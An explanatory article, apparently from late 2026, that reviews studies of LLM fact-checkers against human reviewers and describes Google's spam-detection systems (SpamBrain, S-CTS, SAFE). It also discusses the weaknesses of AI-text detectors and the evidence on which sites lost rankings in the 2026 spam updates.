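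*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* puts the price of checking a claim from scratch at about $7.50. At that price, an article with forty claims would cost $300 to check, and 1,000 such articles would cost $300,000. If the checks caught 35 faulty articles, the publisher would have paid more than $8,500 for each. The $7.50 covers research-quality work by three annotators, so a check by one person should cost less. But even at a third of the price, few publishers would pay to check routine articles, and some would do better to publish fewer of them.

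### How automated fact-checking works

Automated fact-checking usually has three stages. A program splits the text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Some claims need several pieces of evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the founder of Acme was born in France". To check this, the program needs one passage that names the founder, another that names the town where she was born and a third that places the town in France.

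Chen and colleagues tested their system on 491 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, it had to find the evidence in a collection with many irrelevant documents and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was right on 76.9% of the claims when given instructions based on AFP's guidelines, and on 73.9% without them. The 76.9% was the highest score in their comparison, but they did not test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better.

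Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a higher figure for an easier task. Their system searched the web to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and it agreed with careful human verdicts 87.7% of the time. This task is closer to checking a web article than the first one, because it covers ordinary AI-written sentences rather than disputed political claims.

Many of the software's failures come from its search for evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the evidence a program had found with evidence chosen by people. On claims about climate from social media, language models did worse with the retrieved documents than with none. On a measure that gives each verdict equal weight, the best system on biomedical claims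 scored 0.70 out of 1 on those claims but only about 0.31 on the climate claims. So a publisher can't assume a tool that scores well on news will work for medicine or kitchen equipment.

The judging stage can also go wrong when the evidence is complete. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The program found a sentence that said the holiday honours exactly those contributions, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

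This happened in other cases too. Of 34 true or false claims that the program labelled "not enough information" in one test, it had all the evidence it needed for 33. Longer searches used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The researchers mainly used a small open model, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best systems. Still, anyone building a checking tool should look at its final verdicts as well as its search results.

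### Would a 2026 model check better than a hurried editor?

Software could probably do the checking for many claims. In Jain's experiment, individual people who checked the same Gemini sentences without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, while the software was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. The participants were online workers, not professional fact-checkers, and a more practiced group from the same pool later reached 82.7%. But the software was at least a year old by late 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

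Software does especially well when it already has the source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator found 46 claims in AI search answers that their sources didn't support. Gemini-3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. The models wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 claims the annotator considered supported. GPT-5.2 was stricter than a second annotator, flagging 12 claims that this person had accepted, mostly borderline cases that it classed as overstated. For a publisher, a few false alarms do much less harm than a missed error.

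In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) offer more striking evidence that a model can expose experts' mistakes. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for under $3 each on average. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, the errors turned out to be in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones.

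Astra solved each problem independently, without being asked to check the specialists' work, and the people involved then looked into the differences. A publisher can use the same method by having a second model extract the kettle's capacity from the specification sheet, without seeing the first model's text, and comparing the two numbers. The parallel with physics has limits, because a strong model can calculate the answer to a physics problem but not how long Alder Kitchen's guarantee lasts.

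None of these studies compared the best models of 2026 with professional editors on a deadline, but they do make it hard to defend a rule that people must do all the checking by hand. *GauntletScore* (2026) argues that a safeguard that depends on "a tired person remembering to check does not scale". A program applies the same procedure to every page, however many it has already checked.

### What a person still adds

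A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the writer. If a model wrote that the kettle holds 1.5 litres because many kettles do, the same model may find that figure plausible when asked to check it. Asking it many times doesn't solve this, since it may give the same wrong answer every time. *GauntletScore* describes a system that has more than one independent reader check each part of a claim, which should help. But models from different companies learn from much of the same web, and they may retrieve the same inaccurate page, as happened with the chatbots' voter guides. A person can make these mistakes too, for example by trusting the first search result.

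Some facts are not on the web. Only someone with access to Alder Kitchen's records can confirm an unpublished guarantee, and only someone who has handled the kettle may know that its lid sticks. One of Rosenbaum's false quotations was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher. A search could have shown that the words appeared nowhere else, but not that she never said them. Software could have sent her the question, but the answer had to come from her. When the *New York Times* asked, she answered that she "never said that".

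The remaining argument for using a person is that a person can be held responsible. A publisher can question, retrain or dismiss an employee who approved a false safety instruction, and the employee knows this beforehand. Courts are also moving towards making people responsible, after many filings contained invented citations. *GauntletScore* reports that a public database listed 2,292 such cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. EU law likewise exempts reviewed text from labelling only if someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

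Accountability doesn't by itself make a check more accurate. An editor who approves 500 pages in an afternoon is accountable for them but has hardly checked them. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias seems to vary with, so a named sign-off may make people more careful. It works best when the editor also has enough time to check the pages.

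### How to divide the work

Jain and colleagues tested a way of combining human checkers with software. They ran their software 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as a confidence score. On the 280 sentences that scored 62% or less, the software was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of human checkers was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences, about 15% of the total, and the software decide the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

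Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers also showed people the search results and quotations that the software had found, but deliberately withheld its verdict. When they showed the verdict with the reasoning behind it, people did better on sentences where the verdict was right and worse where it was wrong. Irons and colleagues found much the same with paragraphs and explanations. An editor should therefore see the relevant passage and decide before looking at the AI's verdict.

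This advice may need revising as people gain experience. In a later round with more practised participants, seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than having no help.

Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves some errors that no person sees. According to the published figures, the software was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. These made up roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the scheme. A publisher that uses such a system should also have people check a random sample of the pages the software passed.

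The shop with 200,000 fields could check a random sample of 1,000 in under six hours. If 50 were wrong, the error rate for the whole catalogue would probably be between 3.7% and 6.3%, with a best estimate of 10,000 wrong fields. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, that estimate would rise to about 14,000. The shop would have corrected only the 50 errors it found, but it would know that it needed to fix its process or check everything before publishing.

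Alder Kitchen can also concentrate on the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims from each report by importance and risk, because checking all of them would have taken too long. Alder Kitchen might check every safety instruction and guarantee, but only a sample of the sentences about colour and style. An ordinary program, without a language model, can compare prices and capacities with the shop's database. People would then have more time to check alt text and prose with no matching entry there.

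Huang and colleagues' specialists did far better as auditors. After their unaided first attempt, AI systems challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Over four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims again, but the result suggests that experts can be more useful when they settle specific disputes than when they search a long text for errors.

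Publishers can also use hidden claims to test their own reviewers. If a manager puts 20 known errors into a batch of pages and the reviewers find 14, they are catching about 70%. The manager must then remove the other six before publication. Alder Kitchen could use this test to measure the catch rate for its own staff and products, and repeat it to see whether reviewers become less careful after months of reading mostly correct text.

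A shop that checks only a sample does not fully follow Google's advice, which covers everything AI has generated. A shop with a few dozen pages has little reason not to check them all. If a publisher has people check every one of 200,000 fields, they may rush their approvals. Having people check the riskiest fields carefully, and using software and sampling for the rest, would probably leave fewer serious errors online.

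## How does Google use AI to find spam?

Google's main spam detector for Search, SpamBrain, is a machine-learning system that dates from 2018, long before Google staff spoke in Barcelona about using AI against spam. In 2026 Google researchers also described two newer systems, built for video platforms, that use language models to find networks of spam accounts. Google has not said that either one runs in Search. All three systems look for spam, which is a different task from recognising AI-written text.

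### What Google staff said in Barcelona

The source for the remarks on spam is a set of notes by John Campbell of the marketing agency Roast, who attended the event. He published them in *Google Search Central Live Deep Dive, Barcelona* (2026) on 2 October, the last day of the event, and Schwartz quoted the parts on spam three days later.

According to the notes, Google has released more spam updates recently because there is much more new content, and a high percentage of it is spam. The spam team now uses AI to help catch more spam and builds new filters from user feedback. Staff also said that "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content) was increasing in the Discover feed.

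Gary Illyes said that Google filters out 40 billion spam pages a day. Schwartz pointed out that the number had been on Google's website for a long time, so it isn't evidence that spam grew in 2026.

Illyes also warned that scaled content, or mass-produced pages, was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. If a site buys links, Google can ignore the links and leave the site's pages alone. When the pages themselves are the spam, Google has to demote or remove them, and a mistake harms an innocent site more than wrongly ignoring its links would.

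Campbell's notes are a paraphrase and don't name a system or the kind of AI the team uses. The word "now" could refer to large language models or to recent improvements to SpamBrain. Campbell's prediction that Google will introduce "new spam thresholds" appears in his own summary, so it shouldn't count as an announcement.

### SpamBrain, in use since 2018

Google uses an AI system called SpamBrain to check pages, sites and links against its spam policies. It looks for hacked pages, copied text, bought links, scaled content abuse and other violations. *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) traces the system's history through Google's annual spam reports. Google first published the name in April 2022, four years after it began using the system. By the end of 2022, SpamBrain could also identify sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on. It can detect some spam while Googlebot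 is crawling a page, before the page enters the index.

Google has not published SpamBrain's design, but engineers usually train a system of this type on many pages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The system can then score pages that nobody has labelled. User reports can point engineers to kinds of spam that the system misses.

Google documentation that leaked in 2024 lists a SpamBrain score from 0 to 1 for each document, and further scores for whole hosts and domains. Google confirmed that the leak was genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The leak doesn't show how Google calculates the scores or how high a score must be before the company acts.

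According to Rijo, a spam update refreshes the classifiers behind SpamBrain. Suppose SpamBrain gave Alder Kitchen's 10,000 "Best kettle in [town]" pages a spam score of 0.6, and Google demoted pages above 0.8 (both numbers are invented). If an update trained SpamBrain to recognise that kind of page, the score might rise to 0.9, and Google would demote the pages even though the shop hadn't changed them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would also demote these pages, but it would catch more legitimate pages too.

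Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as when it launched. The increase could be due to better detection, more spam, or both. Google also said that more than 99% of visits from Search were free of spam, which is closer to what searchers experience but comes from Google's own measurements.

Google staff described a similar division of labour years ago. In a podcast probably recorded in 2021, Duy Nguyen, who later gave the Barcelona talk on quality, said that a machine-learning model "took care of most of the obvious spam". Search Engine Roundtable quoted him as saying this freed the team for more important work. Google's reviewers still handle the sites that software can't judge confidently. Pedro Dias, a former member of Google's search quality team whom Rijo quotes, says they look for little effort combined with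 a strong intention to make money.

Google also added newer AI to its defences against scams. In May 2025, it said in *Read our new report on how we use AI to fight scams* that these additions were keeping hundreds of millions of harmful results out of Search every day.

Google deliberately gives few technical details, so outsiders know much more about what SpamBrain is for than about how it works. On its page about spam detection, Google says too much detail would help people manipulate the results. It says it learned this "the hard way" and mentions its founders' 1999 paper on PageRank, their method for ranking pages by the links that point to them.

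### The June 2026 report: clusters of video channels

Google's researchers have published more about spam on video platforms. In June 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* described the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which removes groups of accounts that appear to belong to one spam operation.

It addresses a weakness in older filters, which compare each new video with known spam. A spammer with a generative model can make thousands of videos that all tell the same story but differ enough that none matches another. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, therefore look for the operation behind the videos. S-CTS works roughly as follows:

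1. One classifier groups accounts that probably have the same owner or run on the same script. It uses technical signals and patterns of activity over time.
2. Another part of the system turns each channel's videos, sound, transcripts and upload rate into a short written summary. A language model reads the summary and scores how likely the channel is to be synthetic spam.
3. A cluster becomes a candidate for removal if its accounts seem to be connected and enough of them publish similar synthetic material.
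4. The software acts alone when the language model's score is very high and approves channels that are probably genuine. Human reviewers get the unclear cases.

The researchers adapted a Google language model to this task with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added values and leaves the original model unchanged. For example, a table in the model with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million values. LoRA can adjust it with two narrow tables that have a total of 64,000 values, 0.4% as many. Retraining the detector when a new kind of spam appears therefore takes little computing power. The researchers also used software to improve the model's written instructions automatically.

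The table gives the language model's results for three kinds of content. Precision is the share of its decisions that were right. Recall is the share that received a decision among the channels that should have.

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
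| Sexual content and nudity | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content and nudity | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

Out of 1,000 violating channels with sexual content, the model would correctly identify 680 and wrongly flag about 36 others. The researchers accepted missing so many violations because they wanted to avoid removing legitimate creators who use AI tools. The weakest result is for shock and gore, where 28 of every 100 approvals would be wrong. They mainly tested the model on its own, without the cluster requirement, which should prevent some of the false positives.

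It is less clear how the whole system performs in practice, because Google's published versions differ. The full paper mentions test data but doesn't give the number of removals. In an abstract with the same title, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) write that a major video platform has deployed the system and that it terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels over six months. In another version, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) report evaluating the system on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%. That would mean wrongly flagging at most about eight channels a week. The reported saving in human review is about 83 hours in total in one abstract and more than 1,100 hours a week in the other. These figures may come from different trials, but they are hard to combine into one account.

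None of the versions names the platform. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* infers that it is YouTube. This is probably right, because Google owns YouTube and the system needs internal data about the platform's accounts.

Search Engine Journal said only that such a system could conceivably be used on web text. However, it overstated the importance of the paper's reference to Sentence-BERT, a program that represents sentences as lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers mention Sentence-BERT as an existing method and then say that their own system uses proprietary algorithms, so the reference doesn't show that Google uses Sentence-BERT to find spam in Search.

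### SAFE, and the claim about the September update

In *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE*, Montti (2026) reported in September on another Google paper, about a system called the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE). SAFE automates the investigation that a human analyst would carry out on a suspicious group of channels. Montti suggested that SAFE might be part of that month's spam update.

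In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues divide this work among four AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. One agent examines the videos for clear violations and for material that breaks the "spirit" of the platform's rules. Another looks for activity that is unlikely to be human, such as every channel in a group using the same version of an operating system and uploading within the same five seconds. A third maps the connections between the channels. The fourth assigns the tasks, checks the answers and decides whether the group is a coordinated operation.

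S-CTS is built to act quickly on many clusters, while SAFE investigates a case and writes up the evidence. If SAFE can't reach a firm verdict, a human analyst can start from that evidence.

The paper has no test results. According to the abstract, early deployment has shortened investigations, but the paper gives no figures and lists accuracy and speed as things the researchers "will" measure. So Montti had some basis for writing that Google had deployed SAFE, but none for saying how well it works.

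The connection to the September update is a guess. Rijo (2026) compared the report with the paper in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* and found that the paper never mentions Google Search. The file dates from 28 May, months before the update. Vennick (2026) noted in *Google uses AI to hunt video spam through upload times and device clues* that Google had given no launch date and had not confirmed that SAFE runs in Search. Like S-CTS, SAFE judges groups of video channels on a platform that the researchers don't name.

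Google could still use the same ideas on websites. At an event in Zurich on 4 December, it confirmed that its teams share methods for finding spam. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*, published an attendee's photograph of a slide about Discover. Google wrote on it that Discover had "aligned to Search signals that precisely target AI slop", and that complaints and negative reactions from users then "decreased substantially". Google gave no figures on the slide and didn't name the signals.

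The slide is better evidence about Search than either paper because Google states directly in it that Search has signals aimed at low-quality AI content. Southern (2026) also reported, in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, that an eligibility check in Discover filters out policy violations and low-quality content.

Schwartz was surprised by the slide because a year earlier Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with Search ranking. He suggested that articles in Discover are often too new to have many of the ranking signals, but that signals for slop might still work. This would make sense if some of the slop signals concern the publisher, since Google could already know that a site published 3,000 similar articles last month even if the new one is only an hour old.

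### Finding AI text is a different task from finding spam

Even a perfect test for AI authorship would be a poor spam filter, because Google's policies allow useful AI-written pages and ban spam that people write. The test would flag Alder Kitchen's useful AI-written pages on spare parts and miss 10,000 nearly identical town pages if the shop had paid freelancers to write them.

Such a test would also work against Google's October advice. Suppose an editor checks an AI-written article, corrects two figures and publishes it. Most of the words still come from the model, so an accurate detector should still flag the article. If Google demoted everything a detector flagged, it would penalize publishers who had followed its advice.

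No test for AI authorship is perfect. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that high-quality AI content is hard to distinguish from human content because developers train models to write like people. Popular detectors look for imperfections that training leaves in a model's output, and there may be fewer of these as models improve. Short texts are especially hard to classify because a person and a model could easily write the same product title for a steel kettle.

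The more serious mistake for a search engine is a false positive, labelling a person's text as AI-written. Even a low rate would affect many pages at Google's scale. A detector that mislabelled 1% of human-written pages would get 10 million wrong in every billion. At 0.05%, the upper limit that Liu, Tan and Liu report for their video system, it would still get 500,000 wrong. Their figure is for identifying spam networks among candidate channels, so a detector for web text could do much worse. Google hasn't published SpamBrain's thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate how often it makes such mistakes. A site that SpamBrain demotes by mistake has no way to appeal.

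Watermarks can identify AI text more reliably in some cases. The company that runs a model can slightly influence its choice of words so that the output contains a statistical pattern, which a matching detector can recognise. This works only if the company adds the pattern and later edits don't remove it. Mathur and Liu's team want to use watermarks in future versions of S-CTS, but warn that spammers often use open models without them. An honest shop's product descriptions could also carry the same watermark as a spammer's.

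### Why a whole site or network gives better evidence

Looking at many pages together can greatly reduce the effect of random errors. Suppose a hypothetical detector correctly flags 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, which would be far too many for judging single pages. It examines 20 pages from each site and marks the site as mostly AI-written if it flags at least ten.

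If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly marking a site written entirely by people is about one in 90 million. The chance of correctly marking a site written entirely by AI is more than 99.9%.

Real errors are not independent. If a detector mistakes one writer's plain style for a model's, it will probably do the same on all 20 pages, and the chance of wrongly marking that writer's site could be high. Checking more pages reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias. The result would also only indicate authorship, so Google would need other evidence that the site was spam.

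Looking at many pages together can provide some of that evidence. One article about kettles in Leeds may look harmless, but 10,000 versions for different towns reveal what the publisher is doing, whoever wrote them. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, a survey from June 2026, similarly recommends studying how synthetic material spreads on social media, and whether the spread looks natural, over checking the truth of each claim.

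The drawback is that a wrong decision affects more people at once. Outlook Respawn (2026) warned that S-CTS could hit media companies that legitimately run several channels. The published numbers lend this concern some support. If the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters, the average cluster had only 2.6 channels, so many clusters must have been small. A company running three channels from one office could show the same kinds of connections as a small spam operation.

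The researchers say the channels must show a pattern of synthetic spam as well as having connected accounts. They say the cluster requirement protects individual creators who are trying out new tools. They also report that people overturned fewer than 1% of the system's decisions. That is encouraging, but the rate doesn't include mistakes that nobody noticed or challenged.

SpamBrain's leaked scores suggest that Google looks at both individual pages and whole sites, since there are separate scores for the page, the host and the domain. But core updates seem to target individual pages, according to Campbell's notes, which is why some pages on a site can rise while others fall.

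### How quickly Google expects to catch up

In 2026 some site owners began to doubt that Google was still investing in fighting spam. In August the SEO specialist Gagan Ghotra wrote on X that he had suspected Google of moving staff to its Gemini models, because mass-produced lists of recommendations were ranking well. The August spam update had changed his mind, and he asked whether the spam team was still well resourced. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Confirms Its Search Spam Team Is Fighting Spam* that Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, replied "Yes it is". Patel did not give the team's budget or size, or describe its tools.

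John Mueller was more open about the delay in an October interview. David Iwanow asked him about tactics for ranking well in AI search, such as publishing lists of recommended products. Mueller answered that these lists aren't inherently spam, but that building an entire strategy on thousands of them is risky. In his experience, people find a trick, write about it and copy one another until Google's systems can recognise it. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Mueller compared mass-produced AI content to keyword stuffing and white text on a white background, two old tricks that worked only for a while.

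Mueller's comparison is reasonable, but he gave no date, and his answer implies that some of these tactics still work. Mass-produced AI text may also take longer to catch than white text on a white background, which a simple program can find by comparing two colours. Software has to compare the meaning of pages to recognise 10,000 that repeat the same content in different words. Mueller advised businesses to be wary of consultants who promise extraordinary results and to find out what those consultants are doing to their sites.

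## Did the 2026 spam updates hit sites with AI-written pages?

Some sites with large amounts of AI text lost heavily in the August 2026 spam update, but the evidence doesn't show that AI authorship caused the losses. Google didn't say what any of the year's four spam updates targeted. The best-documented sites that fell had also mass-produced pages of little value, which can break Google's spam policies whoever writes them. Reddit's automatic translations, a very large collection of AI text, seem to have risen in the rankings during the September update.

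### The four updates

Google lists the dates and durations of its updates on a public status dashboard. The duration of the September update comes from Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Update | Dates | Duration | What Google said |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 24 to 25 March | 19 hours 30 minutes | "Normal"; may take a few days |
| June | 24 to 26 June | 2 days 1 hour | "Normal"; may take a few days |
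| August | 18 to 21 August | 2 days 16 hours | "Normal"; may take a few days |
| September | 24 September to 8 October | 13 days 16 hours | "Normal"; may take up to two weeks |

Google announced no new spam policies with the August update and didn't say which existing ones it was enforcing. In March, it declined to say what percentage of searches that month's update affected, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026).

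The June update is the only one with a reported official target. Peña de Luna (2026) writes in *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one*, a running log kept at a Spanish SEO agency, that the update targeted link spam. This is doubtful, because PPC Land reports that Google confirmed only that the June update was normal, and Google has usually put "link" in the name of an update aimed at links.

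Google had released no fifth spam update by 2 December. *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026), a monthly round-up published that day, lists only core updates and unconfirmed movement in the rankings. The four earlier updates had started 92, 55 and then 37 days apart, and Peña de Luna suggested in September that spam updates were becoming almost continuous. But by 2 December, 69 days had passed since the fourth began.

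Google gave no reason for the long September rollout. The length is a poor guide to the effect, because the August 2025 spam update ran for 27 days and SISTRIX found smaller changes than on a typical day.

Other ranking changes make it hard to isolate the effects of most of these updates. Google began a core update on 27 March, two days after the March spam update ended. Search Engine Roundtable thought the June update had started before Google announced it. No core update was running in August, although ranking trackers had recorded unexplained movement on 12 and 13 August, less than a week before the spam update. The August update is still the easiest of the four to study and has the most detailed case studies.

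### Four sites that fell in August

Glenn Gabe, an SEO consultant, described four sites in GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). He found some of the sites he examined by looking for large drops after the rollout, and owners who had noticed a loss brought him others. He doesn't name the four he described, so readers can't inspect their pages.

| Site | Mass-produced pages | Reported loss | AI text |
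|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensitive topic | Template pages covering several countries | All rankings for more than 200,000 queries | Large blocks on the template pages |
| 2. Amazon affiliate | Categories and product pages built from Amazon's data | All rankings for more than 14,000 queries | Long passages below the product lists |
| 3. Product information | About 85% of 1.5 million indexed pages | A drop across the whole site, with no figure | None reported |
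| 4. "Risky" niche | More than 250,000 pages | Lower or lost rankings for nearly 25,000 queries | None reported |

The first site covers what Google calls a "your money or your life" topic, one that can seriously affect people's health, finances or safety. A program had filled most of each page from a template, and Gabe found that AI had written the rest. Many queries bring a site no clicks, so the loss of 200,000 queries doesn't mean the site lost 200,000 visitors.

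The second site earned a commission when visitors clicked through to Amazon and bought something. Software had assembled the whole shop, and some categories were long lists of links without pictures. Google's spam policies call this thin affiliation. Gabe had seen many similar sites lose their rankings between about 2011 and 2014, after an update called Panda that demoted low-quality content. Language models couldn't write web pages in bulk then, so a site like this can lose its rankings without any AI text. Gabe doubts this one can recover unless its owner rebuilds it completely.

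On the third site, most pages showed a photograph and some facts that were easy to find elsewhere. The site had aggressive advertising and confusing navigation. It also had a section of user contributions that looked genuine to Gabe, but the drop affected every section. If he is right that the template pages caused the drop, weak pages in one part of a site may also hurt good human writing in another.

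The fourth site had pages for queries that Gabe wishes people didn't search for. Many of the pages lacked what the searcher wanted, and their main links sent visitors to an even riskier site. AI may have written some or all of the text, but Gabe doesn't mention it, and those links alone could explain the fall.

Gabe reported AI text on two of the four sites, where it filled out pages already mass-produced from a template. He identified it with a detector, which typically gave a probability of 97% or more that the text was AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but he is probably right because the sites were otherwise almost fully automated.

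The four cases are good evidence of the kinds of site that lost rankings. When a site suddenly stops ranking for 200,000 queries just after a spam update, the update is probably the cause, although Google has not confirmed this for any of the four.

These four sites can't show how risky AI text is, because Gabe chose them after they had fallen. If 10,000 sites published AI text in bulk and an update demoted 100 of them (both numbers are invented), someone who studied only those 100 would find AI text every time, although 99% of the sites that used it kept their rankings. Also, if half of all sites with this many pages contain AI text, one would expect to find it on two of the four even if Google's systems ignored it.

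### What larger samples show

SE Ranking, a company that sells rank-tracking software, compared the results for 100,000 US search terms on 17 and 22 August. Of the pages that started in the top ten, 16.71% had dropped out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% from 26 to 31 July. Fernandez (2026), in *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*, reports the difference as an 82% increase, which is about 75 more lost pages per thousand.

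That is a large sample with a comparison period, so it is better evidence than Gabe's cases that something unusual happened in August. But SE Ranking didn't analyse individual pages or domains, so its data can't show whether the lost pages were AI-written or even spam. Among the industries it compared, fashion and beauty had the most movement in the top ten and real estate had the least, but that doesn't indicate how much AI text either industry publishes.

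Comparing two dates also counts pages that disappear only briefly. Peña de Luna recorded 97 cases between early August and late September in which a page fell from the top ten to outside the top 100 overnight. In 84.5% of them, the page returned to the top 100 within 48 hours. These brief drops should inflate SE Ranking's July figure too, so they explain the August increase only if they were more common that week.

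His own August results showed much less movement. He tracked eight clients' sites in Spain and compared the week of the update with the week before. The share of search terms that dropped out of the range he tracked was about the same in both weeks (6.7% and 6.5%). The share that lost a place in the top ten rose from 5.6% to 10.8%, but most of the increase came from one site in the events business, where it rose from 9.3% to 33.7%. The difference for the other seven sites was small enough to be chance.

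The September update looked worse while it was running. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, identified three bursts of movement, on 25 to 27 September, 30 September and 4 to 6 October, but couldn't rule out other Google updates during the same period. Among the sites that Peña de Luna tracked, 6.8% of top-ten terms fell out of the top ten each day, compared with 1.8% normally, and a quarter fell out on 4 October.

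Most of those terms soon returned. Peña de Luna had published his method on the second day of the rollout, before he could know the outcome. He counted a term as lost only if it was still outside the top ten a week after the update ended.

| | Comparison period | September update |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the top ten at the start | 377 | 391 |
| Still out of the top ten three weeks later | 11 (2.9%) | 14 (3.6%) |
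| New terms that reached the top ten and stayed | 13 | 6 |

At the usual rate of loss, there would still have been a 26% chance of 14 or more losses. The update may have made it harder for these sites to gain new positions, but the numbers are small. A measurement taken on 4 October would have greatly overestimated the damage.

These results fit the aim of a spam update, which is to demote spam and leave most other sites roughly where they were. But they come from one agency's clients in one country, and Peña de Luna doesn't say how many of the sites publish AI text. He and SE Ranking could both be right, because a sample of every page in the top ten includes spam sites that a reputable agency is unlikely to have as clients.

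The boldest claims about AI text concern a core update, not a spam update. Peña de Luna writes in a log that unedited AI content "collapsed across the board" in the May 2026 core update, and cites SISTRIX data on 8,887 domains. Of those, 5,039 gained visibility and 3,845 lost it, but among the sites that moved most, losers outnumbered winners four to one. The log has no figures for AI-written sites as a group. The losers it lists also include shops that had copied manufacturers' descriptions and sites with near-identical pages for different cities, two practices that long predate generative AI.

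### AI pages that rose, and sites that may have fallen by mistake

Reddit's AI translations of its users' posts ranked very well until the May core update and the June spam update, when Gabe saw them fall sharply. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 1 October Gabe found them rising again in Italy, Germany, Brazil, France and other countries. He wasn't sure why, and wondered whether Reddit had complained to Google or Google's systems were simply rewarding the translations.

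Reddit's translations were AI-generated both when they fell in June and when they rose in September, so something else must have changed. This is evidence against the idea that Google's spam updates demote text because AI produced it. Google may have judged the translations' quality differently, or the pages above them may have dropped. PPC Land notes that sites rise after a spam update mainly because their competitors fall. A small shop shouldn't expect the same treatment, since Reddit is very well known and people wrote the original posts.

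After one spam update, Montti found some ordinary site owners who thought it had hit mass-produced AI content, and others in a private Facebook group who reported that their AI content did better afterwards. Neither group had published its data, so these reports show only that experiences differed.

There is even less evidence about innocent sites. Schwartz (2026) warned in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that any update can cause "collateral damage", and several owners told Gabe about huge drops on 30 September. But to show that a site was hit by mistake, an independent reviewer would have to find no breach of the spam policies and rule out other causes. No published case from 2026 seems to meet that standard, perhaps because mistakes are rare or because owners and consultants seldom name the sites.

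Luxury Bazaar's *Google August 2026 Spam Update* describes one case in which an Italian site reportedly lost almost all its appearances in search results while five versions in other languages kept theirs. The post, from the retailer's own blog, doesn't establish whether the Italian pages differed from the rest, so the loss could have been a mistake or a correct decision.

Some sudden ranking drops are not caused by a spam update. On 18 September, before the update began, one of Peña de Luna's clients, a car-industry site, lost top-ten positions for 29 search terms in one day, according to his tracking software. Four days later all 29 were back, at a slightly better average position than before. If this had happened a week later, the owner could easily have blamed the spam update.

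Google's systems also miss spam. PPC Land reports that invented stories about company earnings were still appearing in Google Finance 19 days after the June update ended. A page that keeps its ranking after a spam update is therefore not necessarily of good quality.

### Was the 1 October edit connected to the September update?

On 1 October, Google told publishers to check AI text by hand. This was a week after the September update began and one day after its second burst of ranking changes. A site owner who had just lost traffic could reasonably wonder whether Google was explaining the loss.

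Google said it changed the page to match its presentations at developer events, which explains the date fairly well. The Barcelona event was under way that day, and Google had announced it in July, long before the spam update.

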